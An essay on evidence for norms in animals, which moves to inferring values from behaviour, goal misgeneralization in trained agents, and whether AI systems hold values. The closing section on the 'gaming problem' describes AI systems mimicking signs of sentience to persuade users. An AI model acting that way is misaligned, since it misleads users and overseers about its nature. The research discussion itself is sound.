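A capuchin's protest at its own smaller share is poor evidence that it holds a norm of equal shares, because the protest also fits a wish for a grape. Similarly, a burglar's anger when his own house is burgled is poor evidence that he believes burglary is wrong, because he would be just as angry if he only wanted his television back.

The burglar would give stronger evidence of a norm by reporting a break-in at a stranger's house, or by walking past an open window when he badly needed money. Animals could similarly punish an offence that did them no harm, follow their group's practice when it leaves them worse off, or hold themselves to a standard that they enforce on others.

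A wish can sometimes produce the same behaviour as a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals, the clearest evidence of bystanders punishing an offender comes from cleaner fish. These eat parasites off larger fish but prefer the larger fish's mucus, and a male will chase away a female that takes it. He isn't the one bitten, but he may lose a meal if the larger fish leaves. Standards that animals seem to apply to themselves raise a similar problem. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) mentions apes that had learned to communicate with symbols and used the one for "bad" to describe their own naughty behaviour. This could be a confession, or the apes may have learned that people use that symbol at such moments.

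### A pattern that others keep in place

Westra and colleagues, who include Brosnan, think the debate about animal norms starts with the wrong question. Researchers usually ask whether animals have the mental capacity that underlies human norms, but they disagree about what that capacity is. Some believe people have an innate system for storing and enforcing rules, while others think ordinary learning is enough.

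The study of animal culture was once similarly stuck. In the 1990s, some psychologists denied that potato washing in Japanese macaques was culture, because they thought culture required teaching or imitation. The field made progress once researchers defined culture by how behaviour spreads and persists in a group, and left questions about the psychology for later.

Westra and colleagues propose to do the same for norms by looking first for a *normative regularity*, which they define as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained if individuals follow it because of how others react when they do or don't. For example, young animals' waiting at a waterhole is socially maintained if they drink last because the others bite them when they try to drink sooner.

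The reaction can be a reward, such as being allowed to join in, and it need not be deliberate. If an animal behaves oddly and the others avoid it out of confusion, that may be enough to make it conform. The reaction can also come from the victim as well as from bystanders. A town where nobody steals because every householder has a shotgun has a normative regularity against theft, even if all its residents would steal whenever they could get away with it.

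This is why marching crickets, which eat those that fail to march, count as having a norm on this account. Westra and colleagues accept this because they want to identify norms first and then investigate the mental processes behind them. Finding a norm would therefore establish very little about moral belief.

Some researchers list the capuchins' cucumber refusals as a possible sanction by the harmed party. To count as part of a normative regularity, though, the refusals would have to help maintain some pattern of sharing among capuchins. The 2003 experiment could not show this, because the person handing out the food was not a member of the troop and never changed what she did.

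### Carrots when grapes are available

Researchers can look for signs that a group maintains a norm by watching how its members treat those who conform and those who don't. They can also check whether an animal conforms more closely when others can see it.

Westra and colleagues illustrate the second method with an experiment by Lydia Hopper and others. The researchers taught the highest-ranking female in each of two groups of chimpanzees to trade one of two kinds of token for food. One female got grapes for her token and the other got carrots, which chimpanzees like less. Most of the other chimpanzees in the carrot group discovered that the second kind of token could be traded for a grape, but they kept choosing the carrot token, as their highest-ranking female did.

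This looks like giving up a preferred food to conform, but the chimpanzees may simply have had a habit of copying her. Westra and colleagues suggest letting them choose both in private and in view of the group. If the chimpanzees switched to grapes in private, the presence of others must have been part of the reason they chose carrots. But that reason might not be a norm about tokens. A low-ranking chimpanzee could prefer to be seen with a carrot because nobody is likely to take it.

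This method is also better at detecting social pressure than a belief that something is right. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras is responding to enforcement, while one who thinks speeding is wrong also slows down on empty roads. If the chimpanzees chose carrots even in private, they might have internalised a rule, or they might just be acting out of habit.

Vervet monkeys raise a similar difficulty. Researchers gave groups of vervets pink and blue corn, after making one colour taste bad. The monkeys kept avoiding that colour after it tasted normal again, and their infants learned to avoid it too. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference tended to switch, even though this meant giving up food they knew was good and nobody else was eating. But copying the locals is a sensible way to avoid bad food, and it is not clear that the new group encouraged the switch.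 Westra and colleagues therefore recommend recording whether immigrants that adopt local habits are accepted sooner.

In one anecdote, two female chimpanzees joined a zoo group whose females walked with their arms crossed. Only one of them took up the habit, and two years later she seemed better integrated than the other. The group may have rewarded her for conforming, or she may have been the more sociable of the two from the start.

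### Naïve normativity

Kristin Andrews, a philosopher at York University in Canada and one of Westra's co-authors, had earlier tried to work out how little psychology a norm requires. *Naïve Normativity* (Andrews, 2020) describes a Mapuche man who added wood ash to corn while cooking a traditional dish. Asked why, he said it was the custom. He didn't know that the ash releases niacin, which prevents a deadly disease. A child who left out the ash would still be corrected. People can therefore follow and enforce a norm without being able to justify it.

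Andrews argues that they can also do so without thinking about what other people believe, which Bicchieri's account of social norms requires. She proposes that four simpler capacities are enough for a basic kind of normative thinking, which she calls *naïve normativity*:

1. identifying agents, as opposed to things that merely move;
2. distinguishing members of one's own group from outsiders;
3. learning the group's traditions from others;
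4. responding to behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate.

She thinks there is good evidence that chimpanzees have the first three. For example, females that join a new group in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire stop cracking nuts with wooden hammers and switch to stone ones, as the group does, although stone hammers are harder to find and work no better. Chimpanzees also treat outsiders very differently from members of their own group. In Tanzania's Mahale mountains, the six adult males of one community disappeared one by one, and researchers inferred that a neighbouring community had killed most or all of them.

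The fourth capacity distinguishes a norm from a wish, but the evidence for it is only preliminary, as Andrews acknowledges. A high-ranking male who breaks up a fight may disapprove of fighting, or he may just want some quiet. Andrews replies that this doubt is like the old worry that all human behaviour is secretly selfish, and she points to evidence that chimpanzees care about one another, such as the fact that they comfort allies that have lost fights.

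This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but an unselfish wish is still not a norm. A mother who hates to see her son lose at chess isn't accusing his opponent of doing anything wrong. Similarly, a male might stop a fight out of pity for the loser without thinking the winner had broken a rule.

### Infanticide on video

An attack on an infant is a promising case for testing bystanders, because chimpanzees unrelated to the infant have little to lose from the attack. Andrews reports that chimpanzees tolerate a lot from infants, including theft of food and tools, and that when a male attacks an infant, even unrelated females scream, bark and try to intervene.

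Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, showed captive chimpanzees videos of infanticidal attacks by chimpanzees they didn't know. For comparison, they also showed them videos of chimpanzees cracking nuts, chimpanzees hunting a colobus monkey, and adult males displaying or fighting. The captive chimpanzees looked far longer at the infanticide.

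Violence alone can't explain this, because the hunting and fighting videos were violent too. Chimpanzees also don't seem to watch videos for longer just because they are unpleasant. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* reports that chimpanzees watched videos of negative interactions for an average of 4.4 seconds and positive ones for 3.8 seconds, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.43).

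A more serious rival explanation is that chimpanzees stare at infanticide because it is rare and therefore strange to them. Andrews cites a count of only five cases in forty years in one community at Gombe in Tanzania. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, which covers similar research with human infants, mentions the argument that looking time is much more sensitive to things that look new than to events that violate expectations about how things go. Showing chimpanzees a video of something equally rare but harmless would help separate surprise from disapproval.

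The chimpanzees also showed no emotional response to the videos. They may have noticed a violation without caring about it, because the infants were strangers, or they may only have been curious. Westra and colleagues object that looking time could not establish a normative regularity in any case, because it doesn't show what the viewer would have done to the attacker.

Real attacks do not always provoke a response either. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a 2016 case in which a male, Frank, chased a female, Irene, into the undergrowth, came out with her six-day-old son and began to eat him. Three other adult females had been with her, and none of the group intervened.

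Bystanders that don't intervene may be indifferent to an offence or afraid of the offender. Westra and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by measuring signs of arousal, such as pupil size or nose temperature, in bystanders of different ranks. If an offence arouses low- and high-ranking animals equally but only the high-ranking ones act, the low-ranking ones probably noticed it but chose not to get involved. Arousal alone would not show disapproval, however, because frightened animals are aroused too.

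### Thieves and bystanders

The best-known experiment on whether chimpanzees punish on another's behalf is Riedl, Jensen and colleagues' *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012). It tested 13 animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crime, punishment and chimpanzees* (2012). One chimpanzee could steal food from another, and a third could then collapse the tray holding the stolen food so that the thief couldn't get it.

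National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* reports that chimpanzees punished thieves who took their own food but not thieves who robbed others, even when the victim was a close relative. It quotes Riedl's conclusion: "In contrast to humans, chimpanzees do not engage in third-party punishment."

Her three co-authors, Jensen, Call and Tomasello, had already studied what makes the victims retaliate. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, they gave chimpanzees a chance to knock away another chimpanzee's food. The chimpanzees did so if the other had stolen the food from them, but not if they had merely ended up worse off. So theft seems to bother them more than having less, which counts against claim 2, that an animal dislikes having less than its partner. The result fits claim 3 better, since these chimpanzees were reacting to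 how another had treated them. But they could be angry at a thief without thinking that theft is wrong, just as the burglar could.

Andrews is not convinced that Riedl's experiment shows an absence of norms. The bystanders may have feared revenge, or may have seen nothing wrong in an adult taking food from an infant. The experimenters chose the offence, and chimpanzees may not regard it as one. An observer could make a similar mistake by concluding that humans have no norms after watching people ignore a man eating with his left hand, in a country where this is acceptable. Westra's approach would avoid this mistake by first finding a pattern that chimpanzees keep to. However, if every failure to punish means only that the experimenters picked the wrong norm, nothing could count as evidence against chimpanzee norms. Riedl's result is at least good evidence that bystanders don't readily enforce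 a rule against theft.

Those who think chimpanzees have norms can also point out that chimpanzees sometimes break up fights without taking sides. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues, 2012) reports that this is rare, but suggests that it serves mainly to keep the group stable and may reflect concern for the community. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* cites the largest observational study to report punishment, in which outsiders intervened in 14 of 175 cases (8%). It is hard to judge whether that is low without knowing how often human bystanders would step in.

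In another experiment, chimpanzees opened a heavy door more often to watch someone hit a person who had behaved badly than a person who had behaved well. Making an effort to see an offender suffer could be a sign of disapproval, but accounts of the experiment differ about who the victim was. Andrews says that the offender had teased another human and withheld food. *Human and nonhuman norms*, which she later wrote with Fitzpatrick and Westra, says that the offender had behaved antisocially towards the chimpanzees, and classes their interest as a victim's. If that is right, the chimpanzees may only have enjoyed the revenge.

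Humans may pass a wordless test of this kind by eight months of age. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, tracked the gaze of eight-month-olds as they watched characters on a screen. When an infant looked at one of the characters, a stone fell and crushed it. Across five experiments with 120 infants in total, the researchers found that infants used this power against characters that had behaved antisocially. Infants might look more at a bully anyway, so the test depends on comparing looks that bring down the stone with looks that don't. The infant preference for helpers did not hold up in a large replication, so this finding should also be treated as tentative until it has been tested in one.

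Experiments with adults can rule out the most obvious selfish motive for punishment, which is to deter the offender from doing it again. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes experiments in which people paid to punish someone who they believed would never find out about it. If a chimpanzee watched a thief rob a stranger and then secretly spoiled the thief's food, that would also be hard to explain as deterrence, though the chimpanzee might still dislike that particular thief.

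### What the sceptics think is missing

Marco Schmidt and Hannes Rakoczy, psychologists who study norms in children, think that only punishment by bystanders can distinguish an objection to a broken norm from frustration at an unmet preference. They are right that the victim's protest can't distinguish the two. But their test is too strict if it makes bystander punishment essential, because how often people punish as bystanders varies across cultures, and many real norms go unenforced. For example, few people would confront a stranger for not holding a door open.

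Schmidt and Rakoczy also share Michael Tomasello's theory that norms grow out of *shared intentionality*, the ability to think of oneself and another as a "we" with a joint goal. If two people are taking a walk together and one wanders off without a word, the other has grounds for complaint, but she would have none if they just happened to be walking side by side. Tomasello thinks this sense of what partners owe each other came first, and that humans later extended it to whole groups.

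The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions evidence that chimpanzees, bonobos and dogs try to re-engage a partner when a joint activity breaks off. We would expect this of an animal that felt let down, but also of one that was enjoying itself. A dog that drops a ball at its owner's feet wants the game to continue, but it need not think she has broken an agreement.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch traces norms to toolmaking. A skilled toolmaker has a mental model of the finished tool and can tell when a hammer blow was a mistake. On Birch's account, only the human lineage developed this sense of correct and incorrect, and our ancestors later applied it to how people behave. Laura Danón (2026) disagrees that it is unique to the human lineage. Chimpanzees choose among different sticks when they fish for termites, which she takes as a sign that they understand what a good tool should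 be like. She also rejects the idea that a creature must either reflect on its reasons, as Kantians require, or simply be driven by its desires.

Danón's example would weaken Birch's case for human uniqueness if it showed that chimpanzees follow a standard, but a chimpanzee may pick a thin stick only because it predicts that a thick one won't fit. It would be better evidence of a standard if a chimpanzee kept improving a stick that already worked well enough. Even then, a standard for sticks would fall short of a social norm, because one chimpanzee could hold it without any other caring whether anyone meets it.

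Andrews cites experiments in which preschoolers protested when a puppet broke the rules of a pretend game, even though they couldn't state the rules. A child loses very little if a puppet plays wrongly, so her protest is hard to explain as a wish for something else. An equivalent experiment with apes would test whether they object when a newcomer gets an arbitrary practice wrong, with no food at stake.

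### Morgan's canon

Many sceptical explanations in this debate rely, openly or not, on Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. Under this rule, we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one would explain it.

Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn the trick, which began by accident when Tony put his head through the railings and took many attempts to perfect. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches. Morgan's canon is good advice in cases like this, because people readily see human motives in animals.

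Under the canon, we should not credit the capuchins with a norm of fairness if disappointment would explain their behaviour. But it is often unclear which capacity is lower. Disappointment in an experimenter is not a particularly simple state of mind, as Oberliessen and Kalenscher objected.

A deeper objection is that the canon is biased, because it protects against crediting animals with too much but not against crediting them with too little. Suppose two explanations fit the evidence equally well, and the higher one is true of half the species that behave this way. Anyone who followed the canon would always choose the lower explanation and be wrong about half of them. It would be more accurate to say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

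De Waal has argued that Morgan's canon can conflict with simplicity. If two closely related species behave alike, it may be simpler to suppose that they do so for the same reasons than that the behaviour evolved twice. The argument works best when the behaviours match in detail, but a capuchin throwing cucumber only broadly resembles a person refusing an unfair wage.

Westra and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers over-intellectualise humans. If people follow most of their norms out of habit and a vague discomfort at standing out, it is unfair to demand more of chimpanzees. But this argument lowers the standard for a norm, so it does not show that chimpanzees meet the higher standard for a moral belief.

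Morgan allowed exceptions to his canon where there was independent evidence that the animal had the higher capacity in question. For norms, that evidence would have to be something other than another protest by a victim.

### From a norm to a moral norm

If chimpanzees never committed a particular offence themselves and punished it on a stranger's behalf, although doing so left them worse off, that would be strong evidence of a norm. But it might be a social convention, like not wearing a hat indoors, rather than a moral norm. Most research on animal norms doesn't try to separate moral norms from other kinds.

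Psychologists usually apply Elliot Turiel's distinction between morality and convention to humans by asking questions. They might ask a child whether it is all right to come to school in pyjamas, and then whether it would be if the teacher allowed it, or at another school with different rules. Children tend to say that permission makes the pyjamas acceptable, but that hitting would still be wrong.

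Nobody can ask vervets what they would think if the rules were different, but some vervets do move to groups with different rules. The ones that changed which colour of corn they ate on joining a new group behaved as people do with a convention. A norm would look more like a moral one if an animal kept following and enforcing it in a group that didn't share it. For instance, a female chimpanzee might go on defending other females' infants after moving to a community where nobody else did. But she might also be slow to learn the local ways.

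## Can choices alone settle what an agent values?

A chimpanzee that keeps defending infants after changing groups may care about them, wrongly believe that her new group expects it, or just be slow to change. An agent's choices depend on its values, its beliefs and how well it acts on them, so a single choice fits many combinations of the three.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. Both motives lead her to call,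 although the first makes her prefer to win the hand and the second makes her prefer to lose it.

Watching Alice play when she knew what Bob was holding would help. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who interprets other people's behaviour is already making a huge number of assumptions.

### From choices back to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and a system learns behaviour that earns a high total. If the rewards at successive steps are $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on, the total is usually

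$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where gamma is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes inverse reinforcement learning as starting from known behaviour and computing the reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) suggested using the method to find out what a natural system is optimising, and a capuchin could be one such system.

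Inferring values from choices alone is difficult because a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. If every outcome is worth nothing to a monkey, throwing its cucumber away and eating it are both optimal. The same is true if every outcome has the same non-zero value, such as 7.

Ng and Russell responded by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere, since all behaviour then does equally well. But the rule is a way to choose among explanations that all fit the behaviour, and an animal's real values needn't be the ones that give the widest margin.

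### Three monkeys that behave alike

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality, bias and confusion. The result is a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

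$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The proof is short because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

The argument was about people, but it works just as well for a capuchin that refuses cucumber when its partner gets a grape and eats it when its partner gets cucumber. At least three odd explanations fit this pattern (its "usual behaviour") perfectly.

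| The monkey | Reward for its usual behaviour | Reward for doing otherwise | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and values refusing | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards |

The rational monkey values refusing cucumber for its own sake when a monkey beside it is eating grapes. The perverse monkey hates refusing the cucumber, but always does what it hates. The third monkey has no values.

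More sensible explanations also depend on the choice of planner. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a perfectly rational monkey that dislikes inequality eats the cucumber, because refusing only widens the gap. Explaining the refusal by a dislike of inequality requires a less rational planner, perhaps one in which the monkey gets angry and throws things. Such a planner is quite plausible, but if researchers may choose any planner, they can't rule out any values.

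This also matters in practice if a keeper wants to give the monkey whatever it values. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever she does, there is some reward function by which she does at least half as badly as anyone possibly could. Without assumptions about the planner, the monkey's behaviour can't rule that function out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation, which is the natural reply, does not rule out the three odd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that all three are among the simplest available. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

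Suppose the simplest combination of planner and rewards that fits the monkey's behaviour takes a program of 10,000 characters. Extra code can work out that behaviour by applying the planner to the rewards. It takes only a little more code to describe a monkey that values behaving in exactly that way, or one that does so out of habit. If the extra code takes 100 characters, each of these odd explanations needs at most 10,100.

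Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of almost the same length that fits the same choices but reverses the signs of both the planner and the rewards. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a monkey that dislikes having less from one that loves having less and always chooses badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would find reasonable is probably more complex than the odd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Describing what these people valued would require separating the effect of the digits from each person's liking for chocolate, and their behaviour doesn't contain all the information needed to do that. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported partly by the fact that people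 disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and the others are enormously long, but she would already have to know which explanation is sensible. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either.

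### What assumptions can do

The usual way forward is to assume something about the planner. A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, which means that it usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. For a choice between a grape and cucumber, with values $Q_g$ and $Q_c$,

$$\frac{P(\text{grape})}{P(\text{cucumber})} = e^{(Q_g - Q_c)/\lambda}$$

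where lambda measures how noisy the choices are. The 2003 capuchins chose grape at least 90% of the time, so on this assumption a grape was worth at least $\lambda \ln 9 \approx 2.2\lambda$ more to them than cucumber. Mistakes are useful here. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of an agent's preferences, whereas this kind of noise also reveals their strength.

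The value of an option combines its immediate reward with what it leads to, so a monkey might refuse cucumber because it finds refusing satisfying or because refusing might get it a grape. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns that remain when choices are the only evidence. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The choice frequencies in each situation must add up to 1, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ unknowns. For a monkey that can eat or refuse in two situations, there are four rewards to find and only two refusal rates to infer them from, which leaves two unknowns.

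Cao and colleagues prove that observing a second environment can remove this ambiguity. If the agent has the same rewards in both environments, and its actions have sufficiently different consequences in each, its choices determine the rewards up to an added constant. Choices cannot determine that constant, because adding the same number to every reward does not change how the agent behaves.

A simplified example shows how this works. Let $d$ be how much more the monkey enjoys refusing than eating, which is negative if it would rather eat. Let $q$ be the chance that refusing makes the human switch to grapes, and let $G$ be what the switch would be worth to the monkey, discounted for delay. With lambda set to 1,

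$$\ln \frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{eat})} = d + qG$$

Suppose the human gives in half the time and the monkey refuses half the time. The left side is then 0. The monkey may be indifferent between refusing and eating and not care about the switch ($d = 0$, $G = 0$), or it may much prefer eating but refuse in the hope of getting grapes ($d = -1$, $G = 2$). In a laboratory where the human never gives in, the indifferent monkey will still refuse half the time, while the one that hoped for grapes will refuse only about 27% of the time.

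This assumes that the monkey knows how likely the human is to give in, and that its values and noisiness stay the same when it moves between laboratories. It also assumes that the monkey is a noisy planner. A monkey acting purely from habit might refuse 50% of the time in one laboratory and 27% in the other, and testing it in more laboratories could never rule this out. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann consider the ambiguity they found worse than the kind that new environments can resolve.

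### When ambiguity matters

An observer may not need to know an agent's exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A keeper who only wants to stop the monkeys throwing cucumber can give them all grapes, whether they were envious or disappointed. But someone who wants to know whether the monkeys mind inequality has to distinguish envy from disappointment.

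Ambiguity about rewards that is harmless in one environment may also lead to wrong conclusions in another. Suppose that refusing leads to a grape half the time and to nothing otherwise. We can then infer only the average reward for refusing from the monkey's choices. If that average is 1, the rewards for getting a grape and getting nothing might be 2 and 0, or 0 and 2, or −10 and 12. If the chance of a grape rises to 90%, the average becomes 1.8, 0.2 or −7.8. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When rewards depend on what an action leads to, and the consequences of actions change enough, the old data place essentially no limit on the rewards in the new environment.

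They add that all such results depend on the agent choosing as the model assumes, and that people are rarely perfectly rational or noisy in exactly the way it assumes. There is no reason to expect monkeys to fit these assumptions either.

### A control is a second environment

Experimenters dealt with this problem long before anyone stated it in terms of reward functions. The 2003 food control, in which grapes piled up in an empty compartment, put the same monkeys in an environment where refusing meant something slightly different.

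Suppose that visible grapes increase the monkey's tendency to refuse by $u$, and that a partner getting them adds a further $w$. If the monkeys are noisily rational, we can estimate both from the completed trades in Emory University's press release, which imply refusal rates of 5% in the equality test, 40% in the inequality test and 45% in the food control:

$$u + w = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.5, \qquad u = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.7$$

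The inequality test alone gives only the total of 2.5, which could be due entirely to the partner or entirely to the grapes. Wynne raised a version of this objection. With the control, the partner's share is estimated at about −0.2.

The control works only if nothing else relevant changes. If being alone made the monkeys more inclined to refuse, we overestimate $u$ and underestimate $w$. A better control changes fewer things, and additional controls can separate other motives, for example by varying whether a human or a machine hands out the food. Every control still assumes that a monkey's values stay the same across conditions.

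### The coin at the end of the level

Artificial agents offer a useful check because their designers know exactly what reward the agents were trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

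The trained agent had learned to go right, not to get the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour in every training level, so an observer who watched it play would naturally conclude that it was after the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

The goal "go to the wall" would also have fitted the agent's behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the network also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward, and its estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, before it went through. The behaviour and the estimates pointed to different goals, so it isn't clear that the system had a single goal.

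In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. As with Davidson's man with the apple, nobody could tell which options the agent treated as the same until the experimenters separated colour from shape.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the coin experiment in *CoinRun*. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin's position was random. A program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, so the agent's result doesn't show that it was trying to get the coin. The researchers think the small difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Like the food control, the simple program shows how often the behaviour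 would occur without the motive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, their agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure whether an agent has a goal or only a habit. In a simple grid, they compared how probable an agent's movements would be if it were heading for some square or following a fixed rule. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and wandered randomly when it started elsewhere.

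The method depends on assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say are necessary, although it seems to do just what they had ruled out. It considers only squares on the grid as goals, and it assumes that agents pursue them fairly efficiently, which rules out a perfectly perverse agent. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to draw up a useful list of goals for anything complicated.

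### Newer work on inferring goals

The coin experiment is several years old, and its agents were very simple. Later work has mostly tried to establish how much an observer can learn about what an agent values from its behaviour, or to improve the assumptions used to infer it.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what past behaviour can reveal about how the agent will act in new environments. Even if that assumption is right, we still don't know what the agent believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that understanding an agent's model of the world would help predict how it will act in new environments, but that the agent may also have learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

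An experiment with artificial agents suggests that modelling beliefs may help in practice. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares programs that predict an agent's destination from part of its path. After half the path, a program labelled BDI, the usual abbreviation for belief, desire and intention, was correct 36% of the time, compared with 28% for one labelled "goal". It was also more accurate than the other programs at every other stage, including with agents that were new to it. But after the whole path it was still correct only 56% of the time.

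Other researchers have tried to avoid assuming that agents choose well. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses demonstrations to learn how agents behave when pursuing each of several possible goals, including their mistakes and biases. It then compares a new agent's movements with each pattern. This is a sensible way to learn about the planner, but it needs examples for every candidate goal. For capuchins, researchers would need examples of monkeys known to object to unfairness, and having those would already settle the debate.

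Training history is another source of evidence. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to pursue objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. The researchers try to predict which objects the agents will pursue in new mazes, with an approach inspired by psychologists' models of how animals learn associations. Likewise, a researcher who knew how often people had given in to a particular capuchin would have evidence about its refusals beyond the refusals themselves.

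Researchers can also look inside an artificial agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence about what the agent internally represents, partly because purely behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or several agents interact. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested something similar for Alice. If her decision procedure estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants money. But researchers would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards.

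### Does the theorem refute the method?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem refutes the idea that choices reveal values without any assumptions. But it applies to people as much as to monkeys, and people routinely work out what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and see finding a minimal set as the next step.

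Some of the assumptions are easy to accept. Valuing something partly means tending to pursue it, so it barely makes sense to say that a monkey always does the opposite of what it values. Such a monkey would seem to value the opposite things. A single choice can still go against an agent's values, as when a smoker who wants to quit lights a cigarette. The difficult cases are those where we can't tell whether a choice was a lapse. A monkey that throws away its cucumber may be showing what it cares about, or it may be hungry and have lost its temper.

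The hypothesis that an agent acts only from habit is a weaker rival in practice than in the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, which real researchers never know. Unlike a list of a monkey's past habits, the hypothesis that it dislikes having less than another monkey predicts what it will do in the next experiment, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. A sceptic could copy each prediction and add that the monkey has no values, but she would then be relying on the hypothesis she rejects to make her predictions.

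So the method can work for claims 1 to 3, given good controls and modest assumptions about what monkeys notice and how well they choose. Claim 4 is harder, because a reward function records only how much an agent values each outcome. A capuchin that thinks unequal shares between two others are wrong could give them the same value as one that merely dislikes seeing them.

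## How can one tell whether an AI system holds values?

A monkey that thinks unequal shares are wrong may behave just like one that merely dislikes them, and unlike a chatbot, neither can explain itself. If someone describes the cucumber and the grape to ChatGPT or Claude, it will readily discuss whether the division is fair and whether it would matter if the monkey that got the grape had worked harder. It is as willing to object on behalf of two strangers as on its own behalf. If a capuchin did this, it would be far better evidence than anything researchers have found for claim 4, that the monkey judges a division wrong even when a third party is the victim.

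A language model's moral statements are much weaker evidence of belief than a person's, because of how the model is trained. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing, which includes many complaints about unfair pay and siblings who got more. They then train it further to give the kinds of answer they approve of. Both stages push the model towards writing what a fair-minded person would write, whether or not anything in it resembles that person's belief, so its statements mainly show what it was trained to say.

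### The gaming problem

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call a version of this the gaming problem. They were writing about sentience, the capacity to have feelings. In their essay, gaming is when non-sentient systems use human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people of their sentience (quoted in YFile, 2023). This can happen without any intent to deceive. The essay adds that many objectives are easier to achieve if users believe the system has feelings (quoted in LSE, 2023). For example, an app trained to keep people chatting may do better if its users think it would miss them.

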